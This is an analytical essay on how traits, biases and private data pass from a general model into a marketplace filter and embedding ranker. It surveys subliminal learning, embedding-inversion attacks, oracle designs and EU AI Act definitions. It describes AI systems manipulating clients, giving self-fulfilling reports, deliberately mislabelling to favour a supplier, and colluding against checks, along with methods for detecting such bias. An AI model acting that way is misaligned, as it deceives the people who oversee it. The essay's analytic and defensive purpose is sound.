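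### The dispute over training methods

Some researchers suspected that subliminal learning was a quirk of how the students were trained. Most experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. A setting called the rank determines how many weights are added. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights.

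They also found that it depended heavily on context. One student trained with a standard opening instruction named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of its answers when that instruction was present and 12.9 per cent when it was absent. The untrained model's rate was 8.9 per cent. This dependence would do little to protect the marketplace's filter, because a filter always reads listings in the format it saw in training.

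Feng and colleagues reproduced the peak at middling ranks and traced it to Nief and colleagues' use of one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. With a suitable rate for each, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as rank increased. Full fine-tuning also produced strong transfer once the student had 500,000 different examples, but repeating the same 10,000 examples up to 40 times did not have the same effect.

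Other experiments also show that LoRA isn't essential. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer under full fine-tuning from teachers whose internal activations the researchers had altered directly, and Mansurov and colleagues also fully fine-tuned their students. So the name "LoRA artifact" seems wrong. But Nief and colleagues were right that a fully fine-tuned student may pick up almost nothing from 10,000 examples.

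Feng and colleagues found that penalties that keep a student close to its starting weights made transfer stronger, although one might expect them to block unwanted changes. They suggest that a preference for an animal is a simple change to the weights, so a student with little freedom learns the preference to fit the data, while a student with more freedom can memorise the examples instead. Developers routinely use such penalties, and a marketplace has millions of different examples. Both conditions would favour transfer if the marketplace's filter began as a copy of the general model.

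### When teacher and student are different models

Several attempts to pass traits between unrelated language models have failed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports tests of transfer in both directions between a Qwen and an OLMo model. After training on numbers from a Qwen teacher that loved cats, the OLMo student named the cat 1.7 per cent of the time, against 1.5 per cent before. With other animals, students often became less likely to name the teacher's favourite. Dubiński and colleagues found that skill at letter counting did not transfer either. A student from another model family scored 9.5 per cent after learning from a skilled teacher's answers and 9.3 per cent after learning from an unskilled teacher's.

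Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer between different models, by running thousands of tests on small ones. They counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and measured how much more those students favoured it:

| Teacher and student (hard labels) | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
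|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 per cent | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19 per cent | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18 per cent | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, different architectures | 14 per cent | 2.5 points |

Chance alone would produce far fewer such runs, so a shared starting point isn't necessary, though it makes a large difference with hard labels. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after training so long that the students got worse at ordinary language, which a company would probably notice and avoid. With soft labels, the advantage of a shared model was much less consistent, and the preference passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models.

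Tang and colleagues tested whether the overall frequencies of the teacher's numbers could explain the transfer, by replacing the numbers with random ones that kept only those frequencies. This preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. If frequencies alone are often enough for transfer, two labels can transmit far less than a thousand numbers can, because their only overall frequency is the share of listings labelled "prohibited".

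Some apparent cases of transfer between models are explained by the wording of the teachers' answers. Feng and colleagues discuss experiments in which teacher models answered ordinary questions and researchers filtered out every mention of the teachers' favoured subject. Students from other model families still picked up the preference. Later work found faint traces of it in the wording, which people and other models could often spot. A student can learn from what a text says without sharing the teacher's weights, which is one more reason to train the marketplace's filter on bare labels.

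### A small filter with two outputs

The marketplace's filter differs from nearly all these students. It is a BERT-based classifier with its own starting weights, trained on hard labels, with two possible outputs. There is good evidence that it will pick up the general model's systematic errors, because those errors are in the labels it learns to reproduce. We have to extrapolate to judge whether it will also pick up unrelated traits. Different starting weights, a different architecture and hard labels each reduced transfer in at least some experiments, so little should transfer when all three are combined. But no experiment combined them with yes/no labels.

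Such a filter can't name a favourite animal, so it is unclear how an unrelated trait would appear in it. A preference for owls might slightly change how it labels listings that mention them. The trait might also be present in the weights without affecting any label, and show up only if engineers later used the filter as the starting point for another model.

There is much more reason for caution if the filter is closely related to the labeller. The small headline classifiers of Ghita and colleagues were pieces of their teacher. A company might also choose a small Qwen model as its filter and a large one as its labeller because both are easy to download. Their weights would differ, but the backdoor results for smaller students suggest that related models of different sizes can still pass on traits through soft labels. Choosing a filter from another family and training it on hard labels would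 avoid the conditions that have produced the largest effects, usually with some loss of accuracy.

Testing a finished filter for one suspected trait may not be enough. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on one trait changed a student's preference for 30 traits of the same kind. In 75.3 per cent of cases, another trait gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald. An auditor who suspects a slant about ivory should therefore also test for slants about bone, horn and tortoiseshell.

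The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give one copy of a general model a harmless preference, leave another unchanged, and have both label the same listings for an unrelated rule. They would then train BERT-based filters on each set of labels, using hard and soft labels and several training set sizes, and compare how the filters treat listings that involve the preference. They should also train students that start from the labeller's own weights. If neither the BERT filters nor these students showed an effect, the preference was probably too weak to pass to any student, and the result would be little evidence that BERT filters are unaffected by a labeller's preferences.

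Researchers would need more than one pair of filters, because training runs vary so much. Dubiński and colleagues' three French-speaking student models ranged from 15.0 to 38.8 per cent. The test set would also have to be large. Reliably detecting a rise from 10 to 11 per cent in the share of owl listings that a filter blocks would take about 15,000 such listings for each filter, or somewhat fewer if both filters labelled the same ones.

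## What embeddings carry into the deployed system

The marketplace can delete its labels once it has trained the filter, but the ranker in variant B reads stored vectors every time a buyer opens a page. Part of the general model's output therefore stays in the serving path even if the model is no longer in use.

This weakens one argument for calling the system bounded. The filter seemed safe partly because it received so little information, whereas each vector can hold thousands of times more than a yes/no label. The ranker needs only enough of that information to order listings, but the rest is stored too.

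### Recovering text and personal details

A text embedding of 768 numbers can preserve much of a text's wording as well as its gist. In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, Song and Raghunathan (2020) recovered between 50 and 70 per cent of the words behind sentence embeddings. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) recovered whole passages in order. Their program guesses a text, embeds the guess, compares the result with the target embedding and revises the guess. It reproduced 92 per cent of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly. From hospital notes containing invented names, it recovered 89 per cent of the full names.

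A vector has plenty of room for this. Storing 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 480 bits, roughly 4 per cent of what one of the marketplace's vectors can hold.

Later work mostly confirmed the result but showed how much it depends on the text. Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated many of the experiments and found that the programs did best on texts of the length they were trained on. They also tried the method on leaked passwords. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, extended it to newer commercial encoders (models that produce embeddings) and got their highest rates with one sold by OpenAI.

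| Text behind the vector | Recovered exactly | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens | 92 per cent | Morris and colleagues |
| Web passages of about 81 tokens | 8 per cent | Morris and colleagues |
| Easy passwords | 36 per cent | Seputis and colleagues |
| Hard passwords | 4 per cent | Seputis and colleagues |
| Health-related prompts of 60 to 80 characters | 47.4 per cent | Elaasar and Lopes |
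| General prompts of the same length | 24.5 per cent | Elaasar and Lopes |
| Program code of the same length | 9.8 per cent | Elaasar and Lopes |

The lower figures from 2026 don't show that newer encoders leak less. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five rounds of correction, while the 92 per cent result took 50 rounds and a wider search. After one round, the 2023 program got no Wikipedia passage exactly right. On the other hand, many health prompts follow stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of", so the program may have guessed part of the wording without much help from the vector.

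Someone may be able to learn personal details from an embedding without recovering the exact words. *Understanding Privacy Risks of Embeddings Induced by Large Language Models* (2024) reports an accuracy of 0.94 in inferring attributes such as nationality and occupation, even from reconstructed text. Song and Raghunathan identified writers among hundreds using 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author, and did 1.5 to 3 times as well as earlier methods based on writing style.

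Keeping the encoder secret gives limited protection. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reconstructed text without access to the encoder or any leaked pairs of texts and vectors, although *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) concludes from its survey of reconstruction methods that all of them need one or the other. Jha and colleagues translated vectors from an unknown encoder into the space of a known one, using only the overall shape of the collection, and then applied an existing recovery method. For some pairs of encoders, a language model acting as judge found that the reconstructions, though rough, revealed something about as many as 80 per cent of the 50 emails tested. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025), the source of that recovery method, reports leakage above 80 per cent for every encoder it tested, also with inexact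 wording. Both figures are for revealing some information, which is much easier than reproducing a text.

### New tasks from the same vectors

A small model that reads embeddings and returns an answer is called a *head*. The simplest kind computes

score = *w* · *e* + *c*

where *e* is the embedding, *w* is a list of 768 weights and *c* is a constant. To get a new task out of the store, an engineer only has to find 769 new numbers. Scoring all 10 million listings then takes about 7.7 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds once it has read the file.

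In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, for example, Askari and Golnari (2026) took chest X-ray embeddings from three encoders without changing the encoders. They trained some heads to recognise medical findings and others to predict patients' sex, age group and race from the same embeddings. Doctors can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray, and they don't need to know it to find a collapsed lung.

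*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) connects the information in embeddings to the principle of least privilege, under which people should get only the access their task requires. A hospital might share embeddings so that others can detect collapsed lungs, but the same embeddings can reveal whether a patient had a chest tube. General-purpose embeddings fit the principle badly because anyone who has them can train a model on them to answer questions the hospital never meant to answer.

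Drexler suggested using much the same technique to find out whether an opaque representation contains some kind of information, by training a model to extract it. The information is there if the model succeeds and probably absent if it fails, unless someone has deliberately hidden it. The marketplace could test its vectors this way for sellers' nationality or dialect. It would need to check the head on listings kept out of training, because a head with 769 adjustable numbers can usually fit any yes/no labels on 769 listings, even random ones.

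The store is therefore more general than the ranking service, though far less general than the model that produced it. Heads can sort, score and search the items in the store, but they can't write, plan or embed new listings. They also can't do tasks unrelated to the stored items, such as medical diagnosis when the store holds 10 million advertisements for second-hand furniture.

### Faults in the encoder

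If the encoder gives two listings the same vector, such as one for ivory and one for imitation ivory, a ranker that reads only vectors can't tell them apart, however good its training data. The encoder can also let an irrelevant feature shift the vector too much. A ranker can learn to ignore such a feature, but only if its training data show that the feature doesn't matter.

Salman, Jain and colleagues deliberately introduced a fault of the second kind in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022). They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in a large image collection and trained a network on the collection. They then froze every layer except the last, which they retrained for other tasks using pictures without squares. The resulting classifiers made more mistakes when a square appeared than classifiers built on a network trained without squares. Adding squares at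 random to the new training pictures, so that they were unrelated to the labels, fully removed the fault when the researchers retrained every layer, but not when they retrained only the last.

Ordinary biases carried over as well. Salman and colleagues trained a network on faces in which most of the men were old and most of the women young. A classifier built on its frozen features still tended to label men as old, even though it was trained on balanced data.

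They explain part of this with a simple linear classifier. When it trains on an example *x* with the correct answer *y* (0 or 1), its weights change by

*η*(*y* − *p*)*x*

where *p* is the probability it gave to the answer 1 and *η* is the learning rate. Every change is a multiple of some training example. If the new examples contain nothing in the direction of the faulty feature, the weight on that feature never moves, and the classifier keeps whatever dependence it started with.

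Some findings are more encouraging. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, agree that fine-tuned models can inherit bias, but found that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct it, often with a negligible effect on performance. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024), a study of BERT classifiers, states a similar position in its title.

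These findings are compatible with Salman's, because fine-tuning can change the encoder. In variant A, the marketplace's engineers can retrain every layer of the BERT-based filter, including the encoder. In variant B, the vectors are fixed before they reach the ranker, and the planted fault was hardest to remove under that condition. Salman's experiments used images, so we can't infer from them how large the effect would be in a text ranker.

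Correcting the encoder later is also slow, because the marketplace has to embed every listing again. It may not be able to do so gradually, since vectors from different encoders are often incompatible. Jha and colleagues embedded the same texts with several encoders and found an average cosine similarity of 0.04 for one pair of encoders and 0.68 for another. A ranker comparing old vectors with new ones could easily treat identical listings as unrelated. Until the marketplace replaces the stored vectors, the encoder's fault affects every system that reads them, much as filters trained by one labeller share its mistakes.

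### What a buyer gets and what a thief could build

The ranker still returns only an ordered list of listings. A buyer can't ask it who wrote a listing, however clearly the vectors reveal the author. The service is therefore not general, even though one of its inputs could support other services.

The extra information can still affect the ranking. Suppose the vectors reveal a seller's dialect, and past buyers avoided sellers who used it. A ranker trained on clicks may learn to place those sellers lower, although nobody designed it to use dialect. Such a ranker would still be bounded, but its ranking would be unfair. The X-ray study offers some evidence that heads use this kind of information. When Askari and Golnari removed most of the easily readable information about sex, race and age, the rate at which the head classified sick patients as healthy differed less between age groups.

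The store of embeddings adds most to what its owner, or a thief, could build. It adds less for listings than it might seem, because their text is already public. Morris and colleagues put the price of embedding 5 million documents of 70 tokens at $35 in 2023. At that rate, embedding 10 million listings of 100 tokens would cost about $100, so copying the website and paying for new embeddings would be much easier than stealing the store. The main exceptions are withdrawn listings. A seller who deletes an advertisement that included a home address would want the marketplace to delete its vector too.

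Vectors describing buyers are much more sensitive. Variant B doesn't have to store them, but a company might save the average embedding of the last 20 listings each buyer opened, so that the ranker has a profile ready. If *u* is that average and *a* is the embedding of a phrase such as "expecting a baby", then

*u* · *a* = (*e*₁ · *a* + … + *e*₂₀ · *a*) / 20

Suppose five of the listings are maternity clothes that score 0.6 against the phrase, and the others score 0.1. The buyer's profile then scores 0.225, compared with 0.1 for a profile without maternity clothes. Anyone with the profiles could sort all the buyers by this score, and could do the same with phrases about illness or religion.

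Public listings also make the theft of private-message vectors more serious if the marketplace uses the same encoder for both. Anyone can read the listings, so a thief who steals their vectors can match them with the text and get up to 10 million of the pairs that many recovery methods need. Those pairs could help the thief recover private messages from their vectors. The safest option is not to store vectors for private messages, and the next best is to use a different encoder and keep the two stores apart.

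### Narrowing the store

The simplest way to shrink the vectors is to round each number to eight bits. Seputis and colleagues found that this barely affected search but made the original text much harder to recover. On one collection, search quality stayed at 0.281 while the recovery score (BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale of 0 to 100) fell from 59.1 to 19.0. On a collection of short questions, the recovery score fell only from 35.9 to 27.3.

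However, their recovery programs had been trained on unrounded vectors, and a thief could train one on rounded vectors instead. A program built to counter another defence, random noise, has already weakened it. Morris and colleagues found that adding a little noise cut their program's recovery score to 13 per cent of its original level, while search quality fell by only about 2 per cent. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, then built a program that estimates and removes the noise before guessing the text. It reached 78 per cent of the score possible with clean vectors for one encoder and 72 per cent for another. Relying on rounding would be unwise until someone has tested it against a program designed for rounded vectors.

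The marketplace could remove more information by storing only what its ranker uses. If the ranker's first step turns each list of 768 numbers into 32, the company can do that step in advance, keep the 32 and delete the original 768. Buyers would see listings in the same order, and the stored data would be 24 times smaller. Some sensitive details could survive in the 32 numbers, but they would be usable for far fewer new tasks. The drawback is that engineers would have to embed all the listings again if they later wanted a ranker that used other features.

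Removing a chosen attribute from embeddings can also remove information the task needs. LEACE, a standard method, adjusts the vectors so that people with and without the attribute have the same average vector. A linear head then can't predict the attribute better than guessing, at least on the data used to make the adjustment. But He and colleagues proved that when the attribute and the task are related, any adjustment that hides the attribute from linear heads both across the whole store and among items with the same task label also removes what those heads need for the task.

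A short calculation shows why. Take any linear score based on the adjusted vectors, and let its average be *m*₁ for listings that buyers like and *m*₀ for the others. Suppose the adjustment also hides dialect within each of these groups, so that the two averages are the same for every seller. If buyers like a share *p* of the listings written in the dialect and a share *q* of the rest, the average scores for the two kinds of seller differ by

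(*p* − *q*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)

Hiding dialect across the whole store requires this difference to be zero. If *p* and *q* are unequal, *m*₁ must equal *m*₀, and the score no longer separates listings that buyers like from those they don't. The marketplace therefore has to accept either a useless score or one that leaks some information about dialect within the groups.

In the hospital data, LEACE left chest-tube status detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. A version by He and colleagues equalises the average embeddings of patients with and without chest tubes within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the accuracy that linear heads lost under LEACE, and left chest-tube status about as detectable within diagnoses. It doesn't hide what can be guessed about chest-tube status from the diagnosis alone. Neither method guarantees that more complicated heads can't recover the attribute, and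 both require someone to decide in advance which attribute to remove and to label examples of it.

Song and Raghunathan instead trained the encoder to leak less information. This reduced text recovery by 30 per cent and attribute inference by 80 per cent, with a minor loss of usefulness. A marketplace that rents its general model can't retrain it this way.

Erasure also does not protect people whose data trained the head. In the X-ray study, removing demographic information left the heads just as likely to reveal which patients they had been trained on, but the choice of head made a large difference. With one encoder, an attack given one patient record used in training and one that wasn't would identify the training record about 69 per cent of the time for a linear head and 91 per cent for a larger head, though the two heads were about equally good at diagnosis. If the ranker learns from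 buyers' clicks, a simple one may protect those buyers better with little or no loss of accuracy.

Elaasar and Lopes recommend protecting stored vectors with access controls and deletion rules suited to the text they encode. Limits on bulk copying should also help. The translation method of Jha and colleagues worked nearly as well with 50,000 vectors from the unknown encoder as with a million, but with 10,000 it found the correct match only about 1 per cent of the time. A thief with matched pairs wouldn't need that method, though. Stricter access also slows the company's own engineers when they build anything new, and the company can't block all access because the ranker must be able to read the store at any hour.

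## Whether a model that only labels and embeds is acting

A seller may lose business on Monday because another program read a label that a general model wrote on Saturday and removed a lawful listing. The model itself answers no buyers and removes no listings, and its stored labels and vectors have no effect until another program reads them. For that reason, it seems natural to say that the model never acts, even when its label led to the seller's loss.

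"Acting" can mean several things here. Outputs have *influence* if they make a difference to the world. A thermometer on a hospital ward has influence because its readings affect treatment, though nothing about it favours one treatment over another. There is *optimisation for an effect* if some process selects outputs because of the difference they make. This happens when a company tries several headlines for an advertisement and keeps the one that draws the most clicks, even though the headline has no aims. There is *agency* if the system itself chooses its outputs to bring that difference about, as a salesperson does when picking words to make a sale.

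The marketplace's labeller clearly has influence. Whether there is also optimisation or agency depends on how the company scores the labels and on what the model has retained from its training.

### The objection to oracles

AI safety researchers have long argued about a similar case, the *oracle*, which *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". That exception is large, because people act on answers. According to *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a reading group's summary of Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, the book counts a pocket calculator as a narrow oracle and says that an oracle may be either a tool without goals or an agent that can act only through its answers. People can also misuse an oracle that works as intended.

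In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the idea that an oracle needs no goals. He argued that to answer a hard question, a system has to decide what information to gather and how to use it, then find a good answer among an enormous number of bad ones. That takes powerful optimisation, which he thought people overlook because telling someone the time doesn't feel like pursuing a goal.

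This point is strong for a system that has to make scientific discoveries to answer a question, but weaker for one that only produces labels. Training the general model did involve powerful optimisation, but that doesn't show that anything selects the labels for their later effects on sellers.

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building advanced AI as a tool, like Google Maps. The program would generate information for a person to "consider, use and export or discard as I wish". *Tools versus agents* describes both tools and agents as calculating which action would maximise some quantity. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool reports it.

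Yudkowsky replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that such a tool is less safe than it sounds. The proposal left open how the program would understand what the user wants, predict consequences, find a plan and explain it. Explaining is hard too, because the program needs some measure of a good report. If the measure is how well things turn out, a false report can score highest, provided that believing it leads the user to do the right thing. A program scored on the accuracy of the user's beliefs can do well by giving a report that makes itself true. In an example Yudkowsky took from a commenter, Viliam_Bur, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The system replies that death is near and certain, and the patient gives up hope and dies, which makes the report correct. Yudkowsky considered "Just make suggestions" an English phrase that nobody had turned into a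 safe specification.

*Tools versus agents* adds the problem of choosing from the tool's suggestions. A superintelligent tool asked how to prevent human suffering would probably return a long list of plans, many of which involved killing everyone, and a person would have to find the good one.

The marketplace's labeller mostly avoids these problems, since it explains nothing and has only two possible outputs. But it lacks the main safeguard in Karnofsky's proposal, a person who considers each output and may discard it. Yudkowsky pointed out that most software doesn't work that way. A car changes its fuel mix without the driver's approval, and a filter blocks listings without a moderator's. *Superintelligence 15* calls systems that run on their own without being directed at a goal "autonomous tools", and the labeller is probably one of these.

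### Advice scored by its results

Drexler accepted in 2019 that oracles affect the world through their clients, and that calling a system an oracle therefore settles little. In section 25 of his report he asks what developers optimise the advice for.

Let *q*(*a*) be the probability that a client follows advice *a*, let *V*(*a*) be the expected value of the outcome if the client follows it, and let *V*₀ be the value if the client does not. An oracle optimised for results chooses the advice that maximises

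*q*(*a*)*V*(*a*) + [1 − *q*(*a*)]*V*₀

An oracle optimised for results *given acceptance* maximises *V*(*a*) alone. Suppose *V*₀ is zero and an honestly described plan is worth 10, but only half of clients follow it. The plan scores 5 on the first measure. If exaggerating the benefits persuades 90 per cent of clients, it scores 9. Even a plan worth only 8 would score 7.2 if it were tempting enough for 90 per cent to follow. On the second measure, the better plan scores 10 with or without the exaggeration and the worse one scores 8, so the oracle gains nothing by manipulating clients.

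Drexler argues that the expected value of an outcome given an action, *V*(*a*), doesn't depend on how likely the action is. This is right if developers calculate *V*(*a*) as though every client had to follow the advice, but it can fail if they estimate it from the records of clients who chose to follow it. For example, if only fit people take up a punishing exercise plan, its followers will have excellent results, so an advisor scored on those records would score higher by frightening everyone else away.

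The change also removes only the reward for manipulation. Drexler notes that the options still have to be good, and that competition may undo the benefit. If developers succeed by having the most popular oracle, the market will favour appealing advice over useful advice, much as it does with news.

### Labels scored by a policy

Labelling goes further than Drexler's remedy because the usual score leaves out results. An expert reads the listing and the marketplace's policy and decides on the correct label, *y*. The labeller's answer, *l*, gets a score *S*(*l*, *y*) that depends only on whether the two match. A correct label scores the same whether it closes a shop or goes unnoticed. If the company chooses its labeller by this score, the choice doesn't reward steering buyers or sellers.

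The same is true of embeddings if engineers judge the encoder by whether similar texts get similar vectors. Each labelling task also ends once the model produces the label, so the task has no long-term goal that self-preservation or extra resources would serve.

However, *y* must not depend on *l*. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed an oracle around this kind of independence, assuming the worst about its intelligence and its wish to escape. Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows:

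1. People ask it to predict some measurable quantity *F*, and it gives an answer *o*.
2. With a small probability, an "erasure event" *E* hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits to find out *F* and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
3. In all other cases the oracle shuts down with no reward, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is therefore

*R* = *I*ₑ *S*(*F*, *o*)

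where *I*ₑ is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and *S* is a score such as minus the squared error. The oracle does best by giving the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody reads its answer. Manipulating readers is pointless, because answers with readers never earn anything.

A blind check of labels has nearly the same structure. When experts label a sample without seeing the model's answers, those answers can't affect the standard they are judged against. This protection is weaker if moderators see the model's label first and only confirm or correct it, because moderators in a hurry will correct an absurd label more often than a plausible one. A company that picks models by how often moderators agree with their labels will then tend to pick models whose mistakes look plausible.

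### Labels scored by clicks and revenue

Blind checks cost money, while a marketplace gets sales figures for free. Suppose it compares two labellers, using each for a month. The first labels 98 per cent of listings correctly, and the site takes $1,000,000. The second labels 97 per cent correctly, but its extra mistakes mostly leave dubious goods on sale, and the site takes $1,010,000. The marketplace would choose the first labeller if it went by the experts' answers, but the second if it went by revenue.

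If the company chooses between the labellers by revenue, the pipeline optimises for an effect, even though neither labeller is itself optimising for revenue. A company that repeats the comparison every month could gradually relax its policy without anyone deciding to. Drexler calls such tendencies *tropisms*, a word biologists use for the way plants grow towards light. For example, useful software tends to stay in use, so a collection of AI services can show a kind of self-preservation that no service in it pursues. He warns against treating this as evidence of a will.

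The more outcome data reaches the labeller, the more such selection can shape it. Picking the best of 20 candidates conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information about what makes money. Training a model's weights on millions of clicks can convey far more, including patterns no engineer would think to look for. An encoder trained this way might learn to place miracle cures close to the items that sick people open, because sick people click on the cures. In YouTube's system, Gemini models propose changes to the ranker based partly on how viewers responded to earlier changes, so the design already includes optimisation for an effect.

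### Predictions that change what they predict

A company that rewards only accuracy can still have problems if it measures accuracy on data that earlier labels have changed. Researchers call a prediction *performative* when it changes what it predicts.

Armstrong and O'Rourke built a small example in which a neural network predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the prediction, a company earns a fixed amount. If the prediction is public, investors and customers react, and the company earns 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the prediction. If a company would have earned 6 and the network publicly predicts 6, the company earns 7.8. The researchers trained the network only on predictions that nobody saw. Its error for unseen predictions fell to zero, but its public predictions were still wrong.

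Suppose instead that engineers kept retraining it on the public results. Its predictions for this company would go from 6 to 7.8, 8.88 and 9.53, and eventually settle at 10.5, because

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5

The final prediction is perfectly accurate, and 75 per cent higher than what the company would have earned if the network had never existed.

Labels can form a similar loop. Say that 1,000 honest sellers and 100 smugglers want to list carved horn each month. The company adjusts its labeller every month so that the share of horn listings it expects to be illegal, *r*, matches the previous month's share. A higher *r* makes the filter stricter with borderline listings, which puts off honest sellers. If the fraction who give up is 3*r*, and the smugglers always come back, the next month's share is

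*r*′ = 100 / [100 + 1,000(1 − 3*r*)]

until *r* passes one third, when no honest sellers remain.

If the labeller starts from the share when everyone takes part, 9.1 per cent, the share rises to 12.1, 13.6 and 14.4 per cent over the next three months. It settles at 16.7 per cent, by which time half the honest sellers have left. If the labeller starts at 25 per cent by mistake, the share rises to 29, then 41, then 100 per cent, when only smugglers remain. In both cases the labeller's estimate eventually matches the data exactly, so a routine accuracy check would find nothing wrong.

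Nobody in this example intended to drive away honest sellers. A labeller scored on one listing at a time would not score higher by driving them away, but one trained for accuracy over many months would, because "prohibited" is always the right answer once only smugglers remain. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) raises the same concern about an oracle that is free to choose its wording, since it may pick the wording that makes its answer come true. People usually want a warning to do the opposite and lead someone to prevent the harm it predicts.

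Sending a random 1 per cent of listings to moderators instead of the filter would catch many mistakes, but it wouldn't break the loop, because honest sellers who have left post nothing to sample. The marketplace would have to exempt some whole regions or categories from the filter for long enough for those sellers to come back. It also couldn't use a second filter trained on the same labels there. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly warn that after an erasure event, people must not put the same question to another oracle, because the first oracle's best answer may then depend on the second's influence.

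The simplest protection is to judge each listing against the policy, without using last month's figures. But policies leave borderline cases, and to decide them a labeller needs some idea of how common illegal goods are.

### A labeller with aims of its own

So far the influence on labels has come from whoever scores them, but it could also come from an aim that training has left in the general model, such as promoting one supplier's goods. The model could then choose some labels for their effects even if the company never used sales figures. This would be agency in the full sense, and blind scoring alone could no longer rule out steering.

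Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, addresses this by restricting the oracle to a short list of answers that people consider safe, or in the extreme case to yes or no. The marketplace's hard labels fit this description. But the design requires that the oracle optimize only the reward for its next answer, because otherwise it could give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together.

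One example is a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer, when people trust no message longer than 5 bits. Asking two oracles for 5 bits each is safe if people can check and reward the first half before requesting the second. If people can check only the complete answer, the oracles could assemble a dangerous message between them.

A model labelling data over a weekend produces 10 million bits, and nobody checks each one before the model produces the next. Fortunately, the bits train a filter rather than reaching a reader as a message. The filter learns general patterns from them, so a labeller with an aim would have to pursue it by influencing those patterns.

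In Section 20 of his report, Drexler considers whether several superintelligent oracles would collude to deceive people. He argues that collusion is fragile and lists conditions that disrupt it: many participants, differences between them, a need for all of them to cooperate, one-off decisions that the others mostly can't observe, and little shared knowledge of the situation. He was thinking of oracles that propose answers and critics that check those answers. His list gives a mixed result when applied to the marketplace.

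Batch labelling uses single decisions, since each run starts without memory, reads one listing and ends. A run therefore can't carry out a plan with several steps, count the false labels so far, or adjust after an inspection. However, every run uses the same weights, and similarity is one of the conditions that Drexler says help collusion. The lack of memory doesn't prevent a constant bias, because ten million copies can all follow a rule such as "allow whatever this supplier sells" without communicating.

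Limited context helps somewhat, because a run may contain no information about which company wants the label or whether anyone will check it. But a general model knows a great deal about the world, and a request to sort a shop listing into one of two classes is a strong clue about the purpose. Drexler considers a worst case in which superintelligent systems infer far more than anyone told them, including that others like themselves exist. He replies that they would also infer that unlike systems exist, some of them in adversarial roles, and would recognise that deception is risky. The strength of this reply depends on the checks the company actually carries out.

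The volume of labels makes weak checks likely. Suppose the model makes 200,000 ordinary mistakes in 10 million labels and also deliberately allows 1,000 listings from one supplier that it should have rejected. Experts who inspect a random 10,000 labels can expect to find about 200 ordinary mistakes and one deliberate mistake that looks no different from the rest.

A second labeller does much better if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If both models are right about 98 per cent of listings, they will then disagree on about 392,000 of them. At ten seconds each, moderators would need roughly 1,090 hours to settle these, which would cost about $16,000 at $15 an hour. The second model would contradict about 980 of the 1,000 deliberate errors. If the supplier had 5,000 listings, these errors would raise the number of disagreements on them from about 200 to more than 1,100. An analyst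 who counted disagreements by seller would almost certainly notice the increase, though the count would reveal only a bias, not whether the model had intended it.

This works because the aim in the example is simple and leaves a pattern in the labels. Other effects may be harder to find. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model trained on it misaligned. A filter with two outputs can go wrong in far fewer ways than a model that writes text, so the danger grows if the company later asks its general model to produce training examples for a chatbot.

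## How laws and regulators treat the general model and the deployed system

If a general model's labels lead a filter to block lawful listings, a regulator has to decide which company is responsible. Lawmakers can attach duties to the general model, to the small model trained on its labels, or to the process that connects them. People face much the same choice when they call an AI product bounded. The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for models and systems. The main American state laws on advanced AI focus on the companies that develop the largest models.

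### Models and systems in the EU's AI Act

*Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's definitions, describes a *general-purpose AI model* as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems. An *AI system* infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. A *general-purpose AI system* is based on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes.

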